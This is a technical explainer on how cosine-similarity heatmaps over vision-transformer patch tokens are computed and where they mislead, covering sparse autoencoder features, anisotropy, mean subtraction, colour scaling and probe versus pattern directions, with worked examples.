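# Cosine-similarity heatmaps in vision transformers: what they show about a learned feature and where they mislead

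## Patch tokens, feature directions and what a heatmap shows

A vision transformer is a neural network that cuts an image into square patches and represents each patch as a vector called a patch token. To find where the network represents a concept, such as a dog or a wheel, researchers often take a vector that stands for the concept, called a feature direction, and measure how closely each patch token aligns with it. They usually use cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point in the same direction, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for vectors that point in opposite directions. A cosine heatmap shows these scores as colours over the image.

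A bright patch may not mark where the concept is in the image. *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision* (Han, Kim and Kwak, 2025) describes a feature called "Despair" in CLIP, a widely used image model. In the paper's example, the feature is most active on a patch of bare floor, but spilled pills elsewhere in the picture cause that activation. The score was a feature activation, not a cosine similarity, but both raise the question of what a bright patch means if the concept isn't there.

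### From image to tokens

The design comes from *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020). It cuts an image of H×W pixels into N = HW/P² patches of P×P pixels each. *Investigating Vision Transformer representations* (Gosthipaty and Paul, 2022) works through an example with a 224×224-pixel image and 16×16-pixel patches, which gives a 14×14 grid of 196 patches. Each patch holds 16 × 16 × 3 = 768 colour values, which a learned matrix turns into a vector of length D. This length stays fixed through all the layers and is 768 in the "Base" model, 1,024 in "Large" and 1,280 in "Huge".

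Patch size sets the resolution of any heatmap. DINOv2 uses 14-pixel patches and turns a 224×224 image into 256 tokens, while a CLIP model with 32-pixel patches turns the same image into only 49. A heatmap that looks smooth has been interpolated from the coarse grid of patches.

A transformer by itself ignores the order of its tokens, as Gosthipaty and Paul point out, so the model adds a learned position vector to each patch vector. Dosovitskiy and colleagues found that after training, patches that are near each other or in the same row or column have similar position vectors. A patch token therefore carries location as well as content from the start, and some of its similarity to a given direction may come from its location.

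The model also puts a CLS token (short for "class") in front of the patch tokens. It corresponds to no patch, and its final state serves as the summary of the whole image. Some models also add register tokens, which likewise correspond to no patch. Drawing a heatmap requires dropping all of these extra tokens before arranging the patch scores in a grid. *Back to Parsimonious Latents* (2026) describes this as standard practice for DINOv3, the successor to DINOv2.

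### How the tokens mix

Each layer of the network adds to a token and does not replace it. Leaving aside a rescaling step called layer normalisation, layer ℓ computes

$$h'_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}), \qquad h_\ell = h'_\ell + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell)$$

where h stands for the tokens. Interpretability researchers call this running total the residual stream. The MLP is a small two-layer network that works on each token separately. All exchange between patches goes through the other part, self-attention.

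In self-attention every token produces a query vector q, a key vector k and a value vector v. Token i then receives a weighted average of all the value vectors, with weights

$$A_{ij} = \mathrm{softmax}_j\!\left(\frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{D_h}}\right)$$

The softmax makes the weights positive and sum to one, and D_h is the number of components in each query and key vector. A token whose query matches the key of a distant patch takes in a large share of that patch's value. Each layer runs several of these operations, called heads, in parallel (12 in the Base model) and combines their results.

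The architecture does not restrict this exchange to nearby patches. Dosovitskiy and colleagues found heads in the lowest layers that already attend to most of the image. In *Do Vision Transformers See Like Convolutional Neural Networks?* (2021), Raghu, Unterthiner and colleagues measured the distance over which each head gathers information, averaged over 5,000 images. The lowest layers had both short-range and long-range heads, while every head in the highest layers was long-range. Any correspondence between a late-layer token and its own patch is therefore a result of training, not a guarantee of the architecture, as *What do Vision Transformers Learn?* (2022) also points out.

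Much of the link between a token and its input patch survives to the final block. Raghu and colleagues compared final-block tokens with the input patches at every position, and found that tokens from the interior of the image were most similar to their own patch. Tokens from the edge also resembled other edge patches. The additive design helps preserve the link, because each layer adds to a token's earlier content, which passes straight through to later layers. The link was clearly weaker in a model that had no CLS token and averaged its patch tokens to classify an image.

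*What do Vision Transformers Learn?*, however, reports that classification from a single last-layer patch token was correct on 75.75% of a validation set, averaged over patches, and concludes that the last layer leaves all tokens with roughly the same information. Raghu and colleagues found that classifiers fitted to single patch tokens did poorly in models with a CLS token. These results are hard to reconcile fully, though a token can carry both a trace of its own patch and a summary of the image. Either way, inferring location from last-layer tokens is risky.

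### What the models are trained to do

The original vision transformers learned from class labels, on as many as 303 million images. In this kind of training, a classifier reads the CLS token and the error is backpropagated through that token. *The Explainability Illusion* (Schaffer, Manor and Michaeli, 2026) points out that in most such models the last layer's patch tokens receive no signal from the training loss. Training therefore does nothing to make the classifier's output meaningful when it is applied to those tokens.

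CLIP learned from pairs of images and captions. One network encodes the image and another encodes the text, and contrastive learning pulls the two vectors of a true pair together while pushing those of mismatched pairs apart. Because images and sentences share a vector space, the vector for "a photo of a dog" can serve as a feature direction, which is one reason heatmaps are so common with CLIP.

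DINO and DINOv2 are self-supervised, meaning they were trained without human annotations such as labels or captions. They learned through self-distillation, in which a student network learns to match the output of a teacher network on different views of the same picture. Self-supervised models have no class directions of their own, so researchers obtain these directions by fitting a linear classifier on top of the frozen network. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) did this for 14 DINOv2 and DINOv3 models, the largest with 7 billion parameters.

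Schaffer and colleagues found that patches on the object mostly score higher than the background in maps from label-trained classifiers, and mostly lower in maps from CLIP-type models.

### Why a direction might stand for a concept

The idea that a vector can represent a concept is older than vision transformers. In a 2013 language model, the vector for "king" minus the vector for "queen" was close to "man" minus "woman", as though the same difference separated male and female in both pairs. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) traces the current form of the claim to a 2022 paper by Elhage and colleagues, which holds that neural networks represent features of their input as directions in activation space. On this view, the further a token extends along the "wheel" direction, the more strongly the network represents a wheel there.

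Individual neurons would be simpler to study, but many of them respond to several unrelated things. Directions are also far more plentiful. A space of 768 dimensions has room for only 768 directions at exact right angles, yet it has room for a huge number that are nearly so. If only a few features are present at once, the small overlaps do little harm. Fel, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Into the Rabbit Hull*, state the hypothesis in this form. A token a is a sum

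$$a = \sum_{k=1}^{c} z_k d_k$$

of unit-length directions d_k. There are many more directions than dimensions, any two of them are close to perpendicular, and only a handful of the coefficients z_k differ from zero.

The hypothesis is false as a claim about every feature. Lee and colleagues list counterexamples, including language models that arrange the days of the week in a circle and a vision model, DINOv2, that appears to represent handwritten digits by closeness to a central point for each digit. The weaker claim that the hypothesis holds for some features has a good deal of support, but hardly any result could refute it.

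A classifier's ability to detect a concept doesn't show that the concept has a direction. *Do vision models know that three is three?* (2026) notes that a flat boundary may separate two classes even when no consistent direction leads from one to the other. Fel and colleagues end up doubting that a single direction describes a concept well, and suggest that DINOv2's concepts are bounded regions around typical examples. A cosine heatmap assumes a single direction, so if the concept is really a circle or a region, the map shows only part of it.

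### Finding directions with a sparse autoencoder

Sometimes the direction comes from a label or a sentence. When researchers do not know in advance which concepts to look for, they often train a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network that rebuilds tokens out of a large stock of directions. In the notation of Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, an encoder turns a patch token e into a list of feature activations z, and a decoder turns the list back into an approximate token ê:

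$$z = \sigma\big(W_{enc}(e - b_{pre}) + b_{enc}\big), \qquad \hat{e} = W_{dec}\,z + b_{pre}$$

The b terms are constant offsets. The function σ sets most entries of z to zero, for instance by zeroing all negative values. Training minimizes the reconstruction error, ‖e − ê‖². The common version adds a penalty proportional to the sum of the activations, so that the network rebuilds each token from few features.

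Each feature k has an activation z_k on every patch and a direction, column k of W_dec. It also has a second vector, row k of W_enc, which determines what activates it. "The direction of the feature" is therefore ambiguous unless the vector is specified. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) treats reading with the encoder vector and writing with the decoder vector as separate operations, and either may be interpretable without the other.

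Joseph, Suresh and colleagues (2025), in *Prisma*, expand 768 dimensions into 49,152 features, and Fel and colleagues use 32,000 features for DINOv2. The number active at once depends heavily on the model and the training recipe. Fel and colleagues allow 8 per token and still account for more than 88% of the variance, whereas the SAEs in *Prisma* have more than 500 active on each patch of a CLIP model.

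An SAE returns directions whether or not they match anything a person would recognise. Chiaburu and colleagues argue that many directions, little overlap and few active features may be necessary for interpretable concepts but do not guarantee them. They also found that several standard quality measures correlated neither with one another nor with a score for how well a verbal description of a feature predicts its activations. A label such as "Despair" is therefore a hypothesis that still needs testing.

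### Three questions about a bright patch

With these pieces in place, the puzzle of the bare floor comes apart into three questions that a heatmap tends to run together:

- Alignment: which patch tokens point along the feature direction?
- Cause: which pixels of the input made them do so?
- Use: does the model's output depend on it?

A cosine heatmap directly measures only how closely each patch token aligns with a feature direction. Its values can be accurate even when the obvious interpretation of the heatmap is wrong.

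The residual stream shows how alignment and cause come apart. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write a token at layer ℓ as its starting vector plus everything the layers have added since. Taking the dot product of that sum with a feature direction d gives

$$d \cdot h_\ell = d \cdot h_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{\ell} d \cdot \mathrm{Attn}_k + \sum_{k=1}^{\ell} d \cdot \mathrm{MLP}_k$$

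and dividing by the lengths of the two vectors gives the cosine. Only the term d · h₀ depends on nothing but the patch's own pixels and position. The attention terms may bring in material from anywhere in the image, and the MLP terms then work on the mixture. A token over bare floor can score high because attention moved something there from another patch, and the final number keeps no record of which term it came from. To recover the cause, researchers have to trace the score back to the input or change the input and see what happens.

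A network may represent a feature that has no effect on its output, so a heatmap does not show whether the feature is used. The simplest case is an output that is a linear function of the tokens, with a weight vector w for each class. If a token is a sum of terms z_k d_k, then feature k contributes z_k (d_k · w) to the class score. Fel and colleagues measure a feature's importance to a task by the average of this product. A feature whose direction is perpendicular to w contributes nothing to that class's score, even if its heatmap is bright.

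The path from an intermediate layer of a deep network to its output is not linear, so the more direct test of whether the model relies on a feature is to strengthen or suppress it and measure how the output changes. Joseph, Suresh and colleagues (2025), in *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders*, did this for CLIP and found that only 10–15% of neurons and SAE features were steerable, by measures of how precisely a change to the feature moves the output. A clean heatmap is therefore weak evidence that the model relies on what the map appears to show, although features that are not steerable alone may still matter in combination with others.

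## How patches are scored by cosine similarity

A cosine heatmap takes only a few lines of code, but several of the steps involve a choice that can change which patch comes out brightest. The usual procedure is:

1. Choose a layer, and a point within it, at which to read the tokens.
2. Run the image through the model and save the tokens at that point.
3. Discard the CLS token and any register tokens.
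4. Compute the cosine similarity between each remaining token and the feature direction.
5. Arrange the scores in the same grid as the patches.
6. Enlarge the grid to the size of the image and convert the scores to colours.

For a patch token x_i and a direction d, the formula in step 4 is

$$\cos(x_i, d) = \frac{x_i \cdot d}{\|x_i\|\,\|d\|}$$

The dot product x_i · d multiplies the vectors component by component and adds up the results, and ‖x_i‖ is the length of the token vector. *Vision Transformers Need More Than Registers* (Shi, Yu and Yang, 2026) uses the same formula for its "patch score", with the image's own CLS token in place of d.

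### Choosing where to read the tokens

The tokens and the direction have to come from the same point in the network. A direction from an SAE trained on layer 8 has no clear meaning for layer 11 tokens. CLIP's final patch tokens share a space with the text vectors only after they go through the same layer normalisation and projection matrix that CLIP applies to the CLS token.

Layer normalisation brings every token to the same length, then multiplies each component by a learned factor and adds a learned offset. Some tokens may be many times longer than others before this step, but their lengths are much more alike afterwards, so the cosine and the dot product tend to rank the patches in a similar order.

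Where in the model the vectors are read also affects how well a map locates an object. *TraceCLIP* (2026) compares several readings of the same CLIP model, scoring each against the text vector for the object's category. The final patch tokens and the value vectors from the last block both located objects poorly. Each patch's contribution to the CLS token through attention in the last few blocks located them much better. The image and text were the same in every case, so a weak map from the final tokens does not show that the model no longer encodes the object's location.

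Discarding the extra tokens is simple but easy to get wrong. Hugging Face's *Transformers documentation* includes code for DINOv3 that skips the CLS token and four register tokens, then reshapes the rest into a grid. Forgetting the registers and keeping the first 196 vectors after the CLS token shifts every patch's score four positions in the grid. A comment in the same code gives the number of patches as 256, but a 224×224-pixel image has 196 patches of 16×16 pixels. Calculating the number from the image size, as the code does, is safer.

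### One score per patch

A 224×224 image split into 16×16 patches has 196 scores, one for every 256 pixels. The finished heatmap often looks as though it has a score for every pixel because interpolation fills the space between patch centres with weighted averages. If two neighbouring patches score 0.71 and 0.95, the pixels halfway between their centres show 0.83, a score that neither patch received.

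Interpolating between patch scores to enlarge the heatmap adds no information, so it cannot show which part of a patch produced the score or where an object's edge crosses the patch. Some enlargement methods also use the original image to sharpen the heatmap. The colours then follow visible outlines, but those outlines come from the image, not from the feature.

The label "pixel-level" can hide the coarseness of a patch grid. *CFM* (2026), which uses an SAE to divide images into labelled regions, enlarges a coarse grid of patch activations and describes the result as pixel-level concept activations. The term is stricter in work on attribution, the study of which parts of an input affect a prediction. In *Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing*, Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2025) define an attribution method as a function that scores each input pixel for its relevance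 to the classifier's prediction. A cosine heatmap does not fit this definition, because it scores whole patches by their similarity to a feature.

### Four ways to score the same tokens

Cosine similarity is only one way to compare a token with a direction, and a small example shows how much the choice matters. Suppose tokens have two components and the feature direction is d = (1, 0). The first component is then the amount of the feature in the token, and the second stands for everything else. One token comes from the object, one comes from ordinary background, and one is a high-norm token, whose vector is far longer than the others.

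| Token | Cosine | Dot product | SAE activation (threshold 4) | Cosine after subtracting the mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object (5, 5) | 0.71 | 5 | 1 | +0.45 |
| Background (3, 1) | 0.95 | 3 | 0 | −0.45 |
| High-norm (200, 200) | 0.71 | 200 | 196 | +0.71 |

The object token contains more of the feature than the background token (5 versus 3), but its cosine is lower. Cosine measures the share of a token that lies along the feature's direction. The object token also contains a lot of other content, which lowers its score, while the background token contains little besides the feature. A patch with little other content can therefore be the brightest in the image even if other patches contain more of the feature.

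Cosine similarity also ignores a token's length. The high-norm token is the object token multiplied by 40, so the two have the same cosine. How much information this loses depends on the model. In *Norm or Direction?*, Yu and Park (2026) tested two vision networks that are not transformers, VMamba and MambaOut. They scaled every token to length 1 and gave single tokens to the trained classifier, which was right 52.5% of the time on average for VMamba and 31.5% for MambaOut. In a segmentation task, the same scaling barely changed VMamba's score (47.9 to 47.5) but lowered MambaOut's from 47.1 to 41.5. For a network like MambaOut, a cosine map leaves out part of what the network uses to recognise objects.

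The dot product keeps length. It correctly scores the object above the background, but it gives the high-norm token a score of 200, far higher than either. Many vision transformers produce such tokens on uniform background, apparently to store information about the whole image, so a dot-product map may show little except their locations.

An SAE adds a threshold. In the example, the feature activation is the dot product minus 4, with negative results set to zero:

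$$z = \max(0,\; x \cdot d - 4)$$

The background token falls below the threshold and disappears from the map. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*, point out that which inputs activate a feature depends on its threshold as well as its direction. In this common type of SAE, the direction and threshold define a flat boundary, and the feature is active for every token on one side of it. A cutoff on the cosine instead selects all the tokens inside a cone around d. With a cutoff of 0.8, the cone contains the background token but not the object token, even though the SAE feature is active for the object token and inactive for the background token. A cosine heatmap for an SAE feature can therefore be bright where the feature is inactive.

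Some SAEs keep only the k features with the highest scores on each token and set the rest to zero, so a feature's activation also depends on the other features. If k is 1 and another feature scores 2 on the object token, the activation of the feature in the example drops from 1 to 0, even though neither the token nor the direction has changed. Zhang and colleagues call this rank interference. A dark patch on an activation map may mean that the feature is absent, that it is too weak to pass the threshold, or that stronger features have displaced it.

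How researchers prepare the tokens before training an SAE changes the comparison again. In *Sparse Autoencoders for Scientifically Rigorous Interpretation of Vision Models*, Stevens, Chao and colleagues (2025) subtract the average token and then scale each token to length 1. This makes the encoder's dot product proportional to a cosine. The feature activation then amounts to a cosine computed after subtracting the mean, with a threshold applied, so a token's high norm doesn't increase the activation. The value of 196 in the table could not occur in such an SAE.

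### The component that tokens share

In many transformers, the average cosine between two patch tokens is well above zero because the tokens share a large common component. Researchers call this anisotropy. If the tokens pointed in all directions equally, the average would be close to zero. The common component affects a heatmap even when it is unrelated to the feature.

To see how, write each token as the mean token m plus a remainder r_i that is specific to the patch. For a direction of length 1, the cosine becomes

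$$\cos(x_i, d) = \frac{m \cdot d + r_i \cdot d}{\|m + r_i\|}$$

The term m · d is the same for every patch. If it is large compared with the differences in r_i · d, the numerator barely varies across the image, and the scores differ mainly because of the denominator, which is the token's length. Shorter tokens then score higher if m points towards d, while longer tokens score higher if m points away from d, because the scores are negative.

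This happens in the worked example. The mean of the two ordinary tokens is (4, 3), which adds 4 to both numerators. Each token's difference from the mean adds 1 for the object and subtracts 1 for the background, giving 5 and 3. But the object token is more than twice as long (7.07 against 3.16), so the background scores higher after dividing by length.

The common component is large in several vision transformers, especially in late layers. *Vision Transformers with Patch Diversification* (2021) reports that the average absolute cosine between patches of an image rose with depth in DeiT-Base24, a 24-layer model, and exceeded 0.7 after the last layer. It found no clear rise in ResNet-50, a convolutional network. *Mechanisms of Non-Monotonic Scaling in Vision Transformers* (Krishna Kumar, 2025) measured three sizes of the original vision transformer on the ImageNet validation set. In the Base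 model, the average cosine between patches stayed between about 0.2 and 0.3 through most of the middle layers, then rose to 0.69 in the last block. The Small and Large models ended at 0.52 and 0.48. A map from the last block therefore has a much larger common component than a map from the middle of the same network.

*Anisotropy Is Inherent to Self-Attention in Transformers* (Godey, de la Clergerie and Sagot, 2024) reports less anisotropy in ViT, the original vision transformer, which had a low average cosine in every layer. Most of the other transformers tested, including models of text, speech and images, were anisotropic in at least some layers. The choice of token pairs may explain part of the difference between the ViT result and Krishna Kumar's. Godey and colleagues drew pairs from the whole dataset, while Krishna Kumar compared patches within one image, which share that image's content.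 If this does explain part of the difference, much of the common component in a late-layer map belongs to the particular image rather than to the model as a whole. The two studies may also have used different trained versions of the model.

One explanation for the rise with depth is that the weighted averages in self-attention preserve what the tokens have in common and shrink their differences. *Anti-Oversmoothing in Deep Vision Transformers via the Fourier Domain Analysis* (2022) proves that attention matrices do this for any input, and that only the common part remains in the limit of infinitely many layers. In signal-processing terms, attention is a low-pass filter, so *Frequency-Aware Token Reduction for Efficient Vision Transformer* (2025) treats tokens with the mean subtracted as the high-frequency part of the signal.

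The proof covers only attention, but a real transformer also has MLPs and a residual stream. *Graph Convolutions Enrich the Self-Attention in Transformers!* (2023) cites a finding by Dovonon and colleagues that transformers are not inherently low-pass filters, and that whether they act as such depends on the eigenvalues of their attention layers. The observation that tokens become more similar with depth is better supported than this explanation for it. *Setting the Record Straight on Transformer Oversmoothing* (2024) lists about ten studies that found this increase in vision and language transformers.

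Some evidence suggests that this similarity harms localisation. *Token Contrast for Weakly-Supervised Semantic Segmentation* (2023) found that patch tokens in late layers were very similar, and attributes poor class activation maps, which score each patch with a classifier's weights, to this similarity. *DINOv3* (2025) reports a related change during training, in which maps of the similarity between one patch and all the others were smooth and well localised after 200,000 steps but later deteriorated. The cosine between the CLS token and the patch tokens gradually increased over the same training, but this does not prove that one change caused the other.

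A few components can also account for most of a cosine. The cosine is a sum with one term per component, and each term is that component's contribution. *All Bark and No Bite* (2021) found that a small number of "rogue dimensions" dominated the similarity between tokens in language models. Calculating the terms for a patch token and a feature direction would show whether a bright patch's score comes mostly from one or two components that are large in every patch.

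### Subtracting the mean

The obvious remedy is to remove the common component before computing the cosine:

$$\cos(x_i - m,\; d), \qquad m = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} x_j$$

In the worked example, subtracting (4, 3) leaves (1, 2) for the object and (−1, −2) for the background. Their cosines become +0.45 and −0.45, so the object now scores higher. The cosines are equal in size only because there are two tokens, which always makes the remainders exact opposites. The calculation shows which token has more of the feature than average.

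Krishna Kumar applied this correction within each image, and the average cosine between patches in the last block of the Base model fell from 0.686 to 0.005. The arithmetic largely guarantees this drop, because the vectors left after subtracting an image's mean add up to zero. If they all have the same length, their average cosine is −1/(N − 1), or −0.005 for 196 patches. Many of the corrected values in the middle layers are close to this, at −0.004. These figures confirm that the raw tokens had a large common component, but they do not show whether subtracting it makes a heatmap more accurate.

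In the Large model's late layers, the average stayed at about 0.11 after the correction, which is possible only if the remainders have unequal lengths. A few very long tokens would have this effect, because they pull the mean towards themselves. Adding the high-norm token to the worked example moves the mean from (4, 3) to about (69, 69). The two ordinary tokens then lie far on the opposite side of the mean from it, with cosines of −0.71 for the object and −0.70 for the background, so there is almost no contrast between them. The example therefore takes the mean over ordinary tokens only. In practice, a median or a mean that excludes the longest tokens would serve the same purpose.

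Subtracting an image's own mean also removes information about whether the concept is present. The patch vectors that remain add up to zero, so their dot products with any direction also add up to zero. Unless every product is zero, some patches score above zero and others below, even in an image that does not contain the concept. In a close-up of fur, where every patch contains the "fur" feature, subtracting the mean removes most of the feature and leaves only small differences between patches.

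Subtracting the mean of a whole dataset avoids this problem because it removes only what the images have in common. It is also the natural choice for an SAE trained on centred tokens. *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) centres its tokens so that the SAE learns variation around the average rather than a shared offset, and uses the same mean for training, evaluation and feature discovery. The SAE's directions therefore describe departures from that mean, and comparing them with raw tokens brings back the term m · d, which the SAE was not trained to model. However, subtracting a dataset mean leaves in whatever is common to all the patches of one image, and the within-image measurements suggest that this can be a lot.

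### When the coordinates are arbitrary

A more general objection is that cosine similarity between learned vectors can depend on a scaling that training does not determine. *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?* (Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus, 2024) studies models that predict a user's interest in an item from the dot product of a user vector and an item vector. If one component of every user vector becomes ten times larger and the same component of every item vector becomes ten times smaller, the dot products and therefore the predictions stay the same, but the cosines between items change. One way of training these models allows any such scaling, and the paper shows that one choice makes the cosine between any two different items exactly zero.

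The result does not hold for another common way of training, which penalises large user vectors and large item vectors separately and has a single solution, apart from rotations that leave cosines unchanged. According to the paper, even with this training, nobody knows whether the resulting cosines are the best measure of similarity. The researchers proved their results only for linear models. They expect similar or worse problems in deep networks but do not demonstrate them.

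Bouhsine (2026) replies in *In Defense of Cosine Similarity* that the problem comes from how a model is trained, not from cosine similarity itself. If a model scales its vectors to length 1 during training, as CLIP does, a change of scale would alter its predictions, so the scaling is no longer arbitrary. Bouhsine accepts that the objection still holds when researchers normalise vectors only after training.

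Most heatmaps fall into that category, including those made with CLIP. CLIP is trained by comparing captions with whole images, never with individual patch tokens. The defence therefore covers the cosine between an image and a sentence, but not between a patch and a sentence.

Patch tokens can be transformed in more ways without changing the model's output after layer normalisation than before it. After normalisation, a token goes straight into a linear layer, so multiplying the token by any invertible matrix D and the layer's weights by D⁻¹ would leave the output unchanged. The learned scaling factors in layer normalisation are an example of this, since the next layer's weights could absorb them. Before normalisation, fewer transformations preserve the output, because the normalisation step depends on the relative sizes of the token's components.

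A change of coordinates can reverse the cosine ranking of two tokens without changing the model's predictions, provided the next layer undoes it. In the worked example, replacing each token (a, b) with (a, b − a) turns the object token into (5, 0) and the background token into (3, −2). If d is a set of classifier weights, it remains (1, 0), and the dot products are still 5 and 3. But the object's cosine rises from 0.71 to 1.00 and the background's falls from 0.95 to 0.83, so the object now ranks higher.

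*Gauge Freedom and Metric Dependence in Neural Representation Spaces* (Cain, 2026) applies this kind of change to two small trained networks, neither of them a transformer. Cosines between pairs of inputs moved by 0.13 on average in one network and 0.05 in the other, while the predictions stayed the same. Typically, one or two of each input's ten nearest neighbours also changed, and the neighbours common to the before and after lists made up 72% of all those on either list.

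These results show that a cosine can depend on details that do not affect the model's behaviour, but not that cosine heatmaps of vision transformers are meaningless. The coordinates that training produces may work well for heatmaps, though no theorem guarantees it. Whitening, which Cain discusses as a standard choice of coordinates, rescales the tokens so that they vary equally in every direction. If the direction d is transformed in the same way, the resulting cosines do not depend on the coordinates that training produced.

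### From scores to colours

Plotting software usually stretches the colours to fit each image. The lowest score s_min gets the coldest colour, the highest score s_max gets the hottest, and every other score s falls in between:

$$c = \frac{s - s_{\min}}{s_{\max} - s_{\min}}$$

Rescaling each image's scores so that the lowest becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1 hides how large the scores were. Suppose the cosines run from 0.02 to 0.05 in one image and from 0.2 to 0.5 in another. A patch at 0.035 in the first image gets the same colour as a patch at 0.35 in the second, and if the patterns match, the two heatmaps are identical. Scores as low as 0.05 may mean very little, because two random directions in a 768-dimensional space typically have a cosine of about 0.04 in size. Only a comparison with random directions would show whether the scores are larger than chance would produce.

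In the worked example, stretching the colour scale gives the lowest raw cosine, 0.71, the coldest colour on the map and the highest, 0.95, the hottest. With the dot product, the high-norm token gets the hottest colour. The object scores 5 and the background 3, but that difference covers only 1% of the colour scale, so a viewer couldn't tell them apart.

Separate normalisation can also hide differences in strength between features. *VisualScratchpad* (2026), a tool for studying vision-language models, charts SAE features against tokens and normalises each column separately "for clearer visualization". This makes patterns within a column easier to see, but readers can no longer use the colours to compare strength between columns. A colour bar with the actual scores, or one fixed range for all the images, avoids the problem.

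Many heatmaps also clip the scores, giving everything below zero the same colour as zero. In the worked example, the background token scores −0.45 after the mean is subtracted, so it has clearly less of the feature than average, but on a clipped map it looks the same as a patch that scores exactly 0. Some measures of localisation also ignore negative scores. Anani and colleagues use one that adds up only the positive scores in each part of an image, so strongly negative patches count no more than neutral ones. Yet low scores can be useful. When *AnchorPrune* (2026) used CLIP's patch–text similarity to help choose which patches a vision-language model should keep, reversing the sign of the scores improved results on two of three benchmarks and barely changed the other.

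## Where the direction comes from and how that changes the map

The worked example in the previous section took the feature direction as given. In practice researchers have to estimate it, and different methods give different vectors for the same concept. Besides CLIP's text vectors and an image's own CLS token, five kinds of direction are common:

| Direction | How researchers obtain it | What a high cosine means |
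|---|---|---|
| SAE decoder vector | Take the feature's column of W_dec | The token resembles what the feature adds to a reconstruction |
| SAE encoder vector | Take the feature's row of W_enc | The token resembles the input that activates the feature most efficiently |
| Linear probe weights | Train a linear classifier to separate tokens with the concept from tokens without it | The token has the mix of components that best separates the two groups |
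| Difference of class means | Subtract the average token without the concept from the average token with it | The token points the way the two groups differ on average |
| Class vector | Take the class's row of weights from the model's own final layer | The token resembles a CLS token that would score high for the class |

The decoder vector and the difference of means describe what a concept adds to a token. The other three are weights for computing a score from a token, and the weights that best detect a concept often differ from the vector that encodes it.

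### Detecting a concept and encoding it

Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues explain the difference for brain recordings in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* (2013). Researchers often read a classifier's weights on such recordings as a map of the brain regions involved. In the paper's simplest example, one sensor records the signal of interest plus a heartbeat, and a second sensor records only the heartbeat. Subtracting the second reading from the first leaves the signal, so the best weights are (1, −1). The second sensor gets a weight of the same size as the first, although it records none of the signal.

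They call the vector a that describes how a signal s appears in the data a pattern, and the vector w that recovers the signal from the data a filter:

$$x = a\,s + \varepsilon, \qquad \hat{s} = w \cdot x$$

Here ε is everything in the data except the signal. A good filter has to respond to the signal and cancel ε, so if ε overlaps with the pattern, the filter's direction must differ from the pattern's.

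The same thing happens with patch tokens. Suppose a dog adds (3, 0) to a token, grass adds (−2, 1), and bare ground adds nothing. In the training images, grass is equally common with and without a dog. A probe fitted by least squares then gets weights proportional to (1, 2), because grass cancels out in that direction (−2 + 2 × 1 = 0). With weights (1, 2), every patch with a dog scores 3 and every patch without one scores 0. The difference of means is instead (3, 0), because grass contributes equally to both averages.

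Now suppose the researcher draws a heatmap for a new image in which grass adds (0, 1), without lowering the first component.

| Patch | Token | Dot product with probe (1, 2) | Cosine with probe (1, 2) | Cosine with mean difference (3, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | (3, 0) | 3 | 0.45 | 1.00 |
| Dog on familiar grass | (1, 1) | 3 | 0.95 | 0.71 |
| Familiar grass | (−2, 1) | 0 | 0.00 | −0.89 |
| New grass | (0, 1) | 2 | 0.89 | 0.00 |

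The new grass has twice the dog's cosine with the probe, so the "dog" map highlights the lawn. The probe learned to add 2 for each unit of grass to offset what grass subtracted, but the new grass subtracts nothing. The cosine is misleading even on familiar images, because a dog on grass has the same probe score as a dog alone but twice the cosine.

The difference of means can give a high cosine to grass that points in nearly the same direction as the dog. If grass added (2, 1) instead, its cosine with (3, 0) would be 0.89. A probe fitted to those images would have weights proportional to (1, −2) and would give that grass a score of 0. The probe's score is better for finding dogs in images like the training set, but the difference of means better identifies the dog's direction.

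Haufe and colleagues also give a formula for turning a filter into its pattern:

$$a = \frac{\Sigma_x\, w}{\mathrm{Var}(\hat{s})}$$

where Σ_x is the covariance matrix of the data. If the four kinds of training patch (bare ground, dog, grass, dog on grass) are equally common, the calculation is

$$\Sigma_x w = \begin{pmatrix} 3.25 & -0.5 \\ -0.5 & 0.25 \end{pmatrix} \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 2 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 2.25 \\ 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

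which points the same way as the difference of means. Anyone who has a probe and a sample of tokens can make this conversion before drawing a map. The result is only as good as the probe, since the formula recovers the pattern of whatever the probe extracts.

According to Haufe and colleagues, a filter can replace its pattern only if the components of the data are uncorrelated, which is hardly ever true of brain recordings. In general, the components also need equal variances. Whitened tokens meet both conditions, so their filter and pattern point in the same direction.

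### Concept activation vectors

Researchers who study image classifiers usually call a probe's weight vector a concept activation vector (CAV). In *Navigating Neural Space*, Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2022) apply the distinction between filters and patterns to these vectors. For a concept that is either present or absent, their pattern version is the difference between the class means.

They compared the pattern vector with the probe on three datasets in which they controlled the concept: skin photographs with a timestamp added to 1% of the melanoma images, hand X-rays with raised brightness, and synthetic birds with interchangeable parts. They computed the true direction from pairs of images with and without the concept. In all 13 convolutional layers of a VGG16 network, the pattern vector had a higher cosine similarity with the true direction, but the probe was better at separating images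 with the concept from images without it. Rescaling the activations before fitting brought the probe closer to the true direction, but not as close as the pattern vector.

The test favors the pattern vector, because a difference within pairs of images is a kind of difference of means. The networks were also convolutional. The algebra doesn't depend on the architecture, but how far probes tilt in a vision transformer has to be measured separately.

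A difference of means also retains content that tends to occur with the concept. Suppose 80% of the dog patches in the example contain the familiar grass, compared with 20% of the others. The difference of means becomes (1.8, 0.6), and the cosine of the new grass rises from 0 to 0.32. The least-squares probe's weights stay at (1, 2). For a difference of means, balancing the two groups so that they differ in little besides the concept matters more than any later correction.

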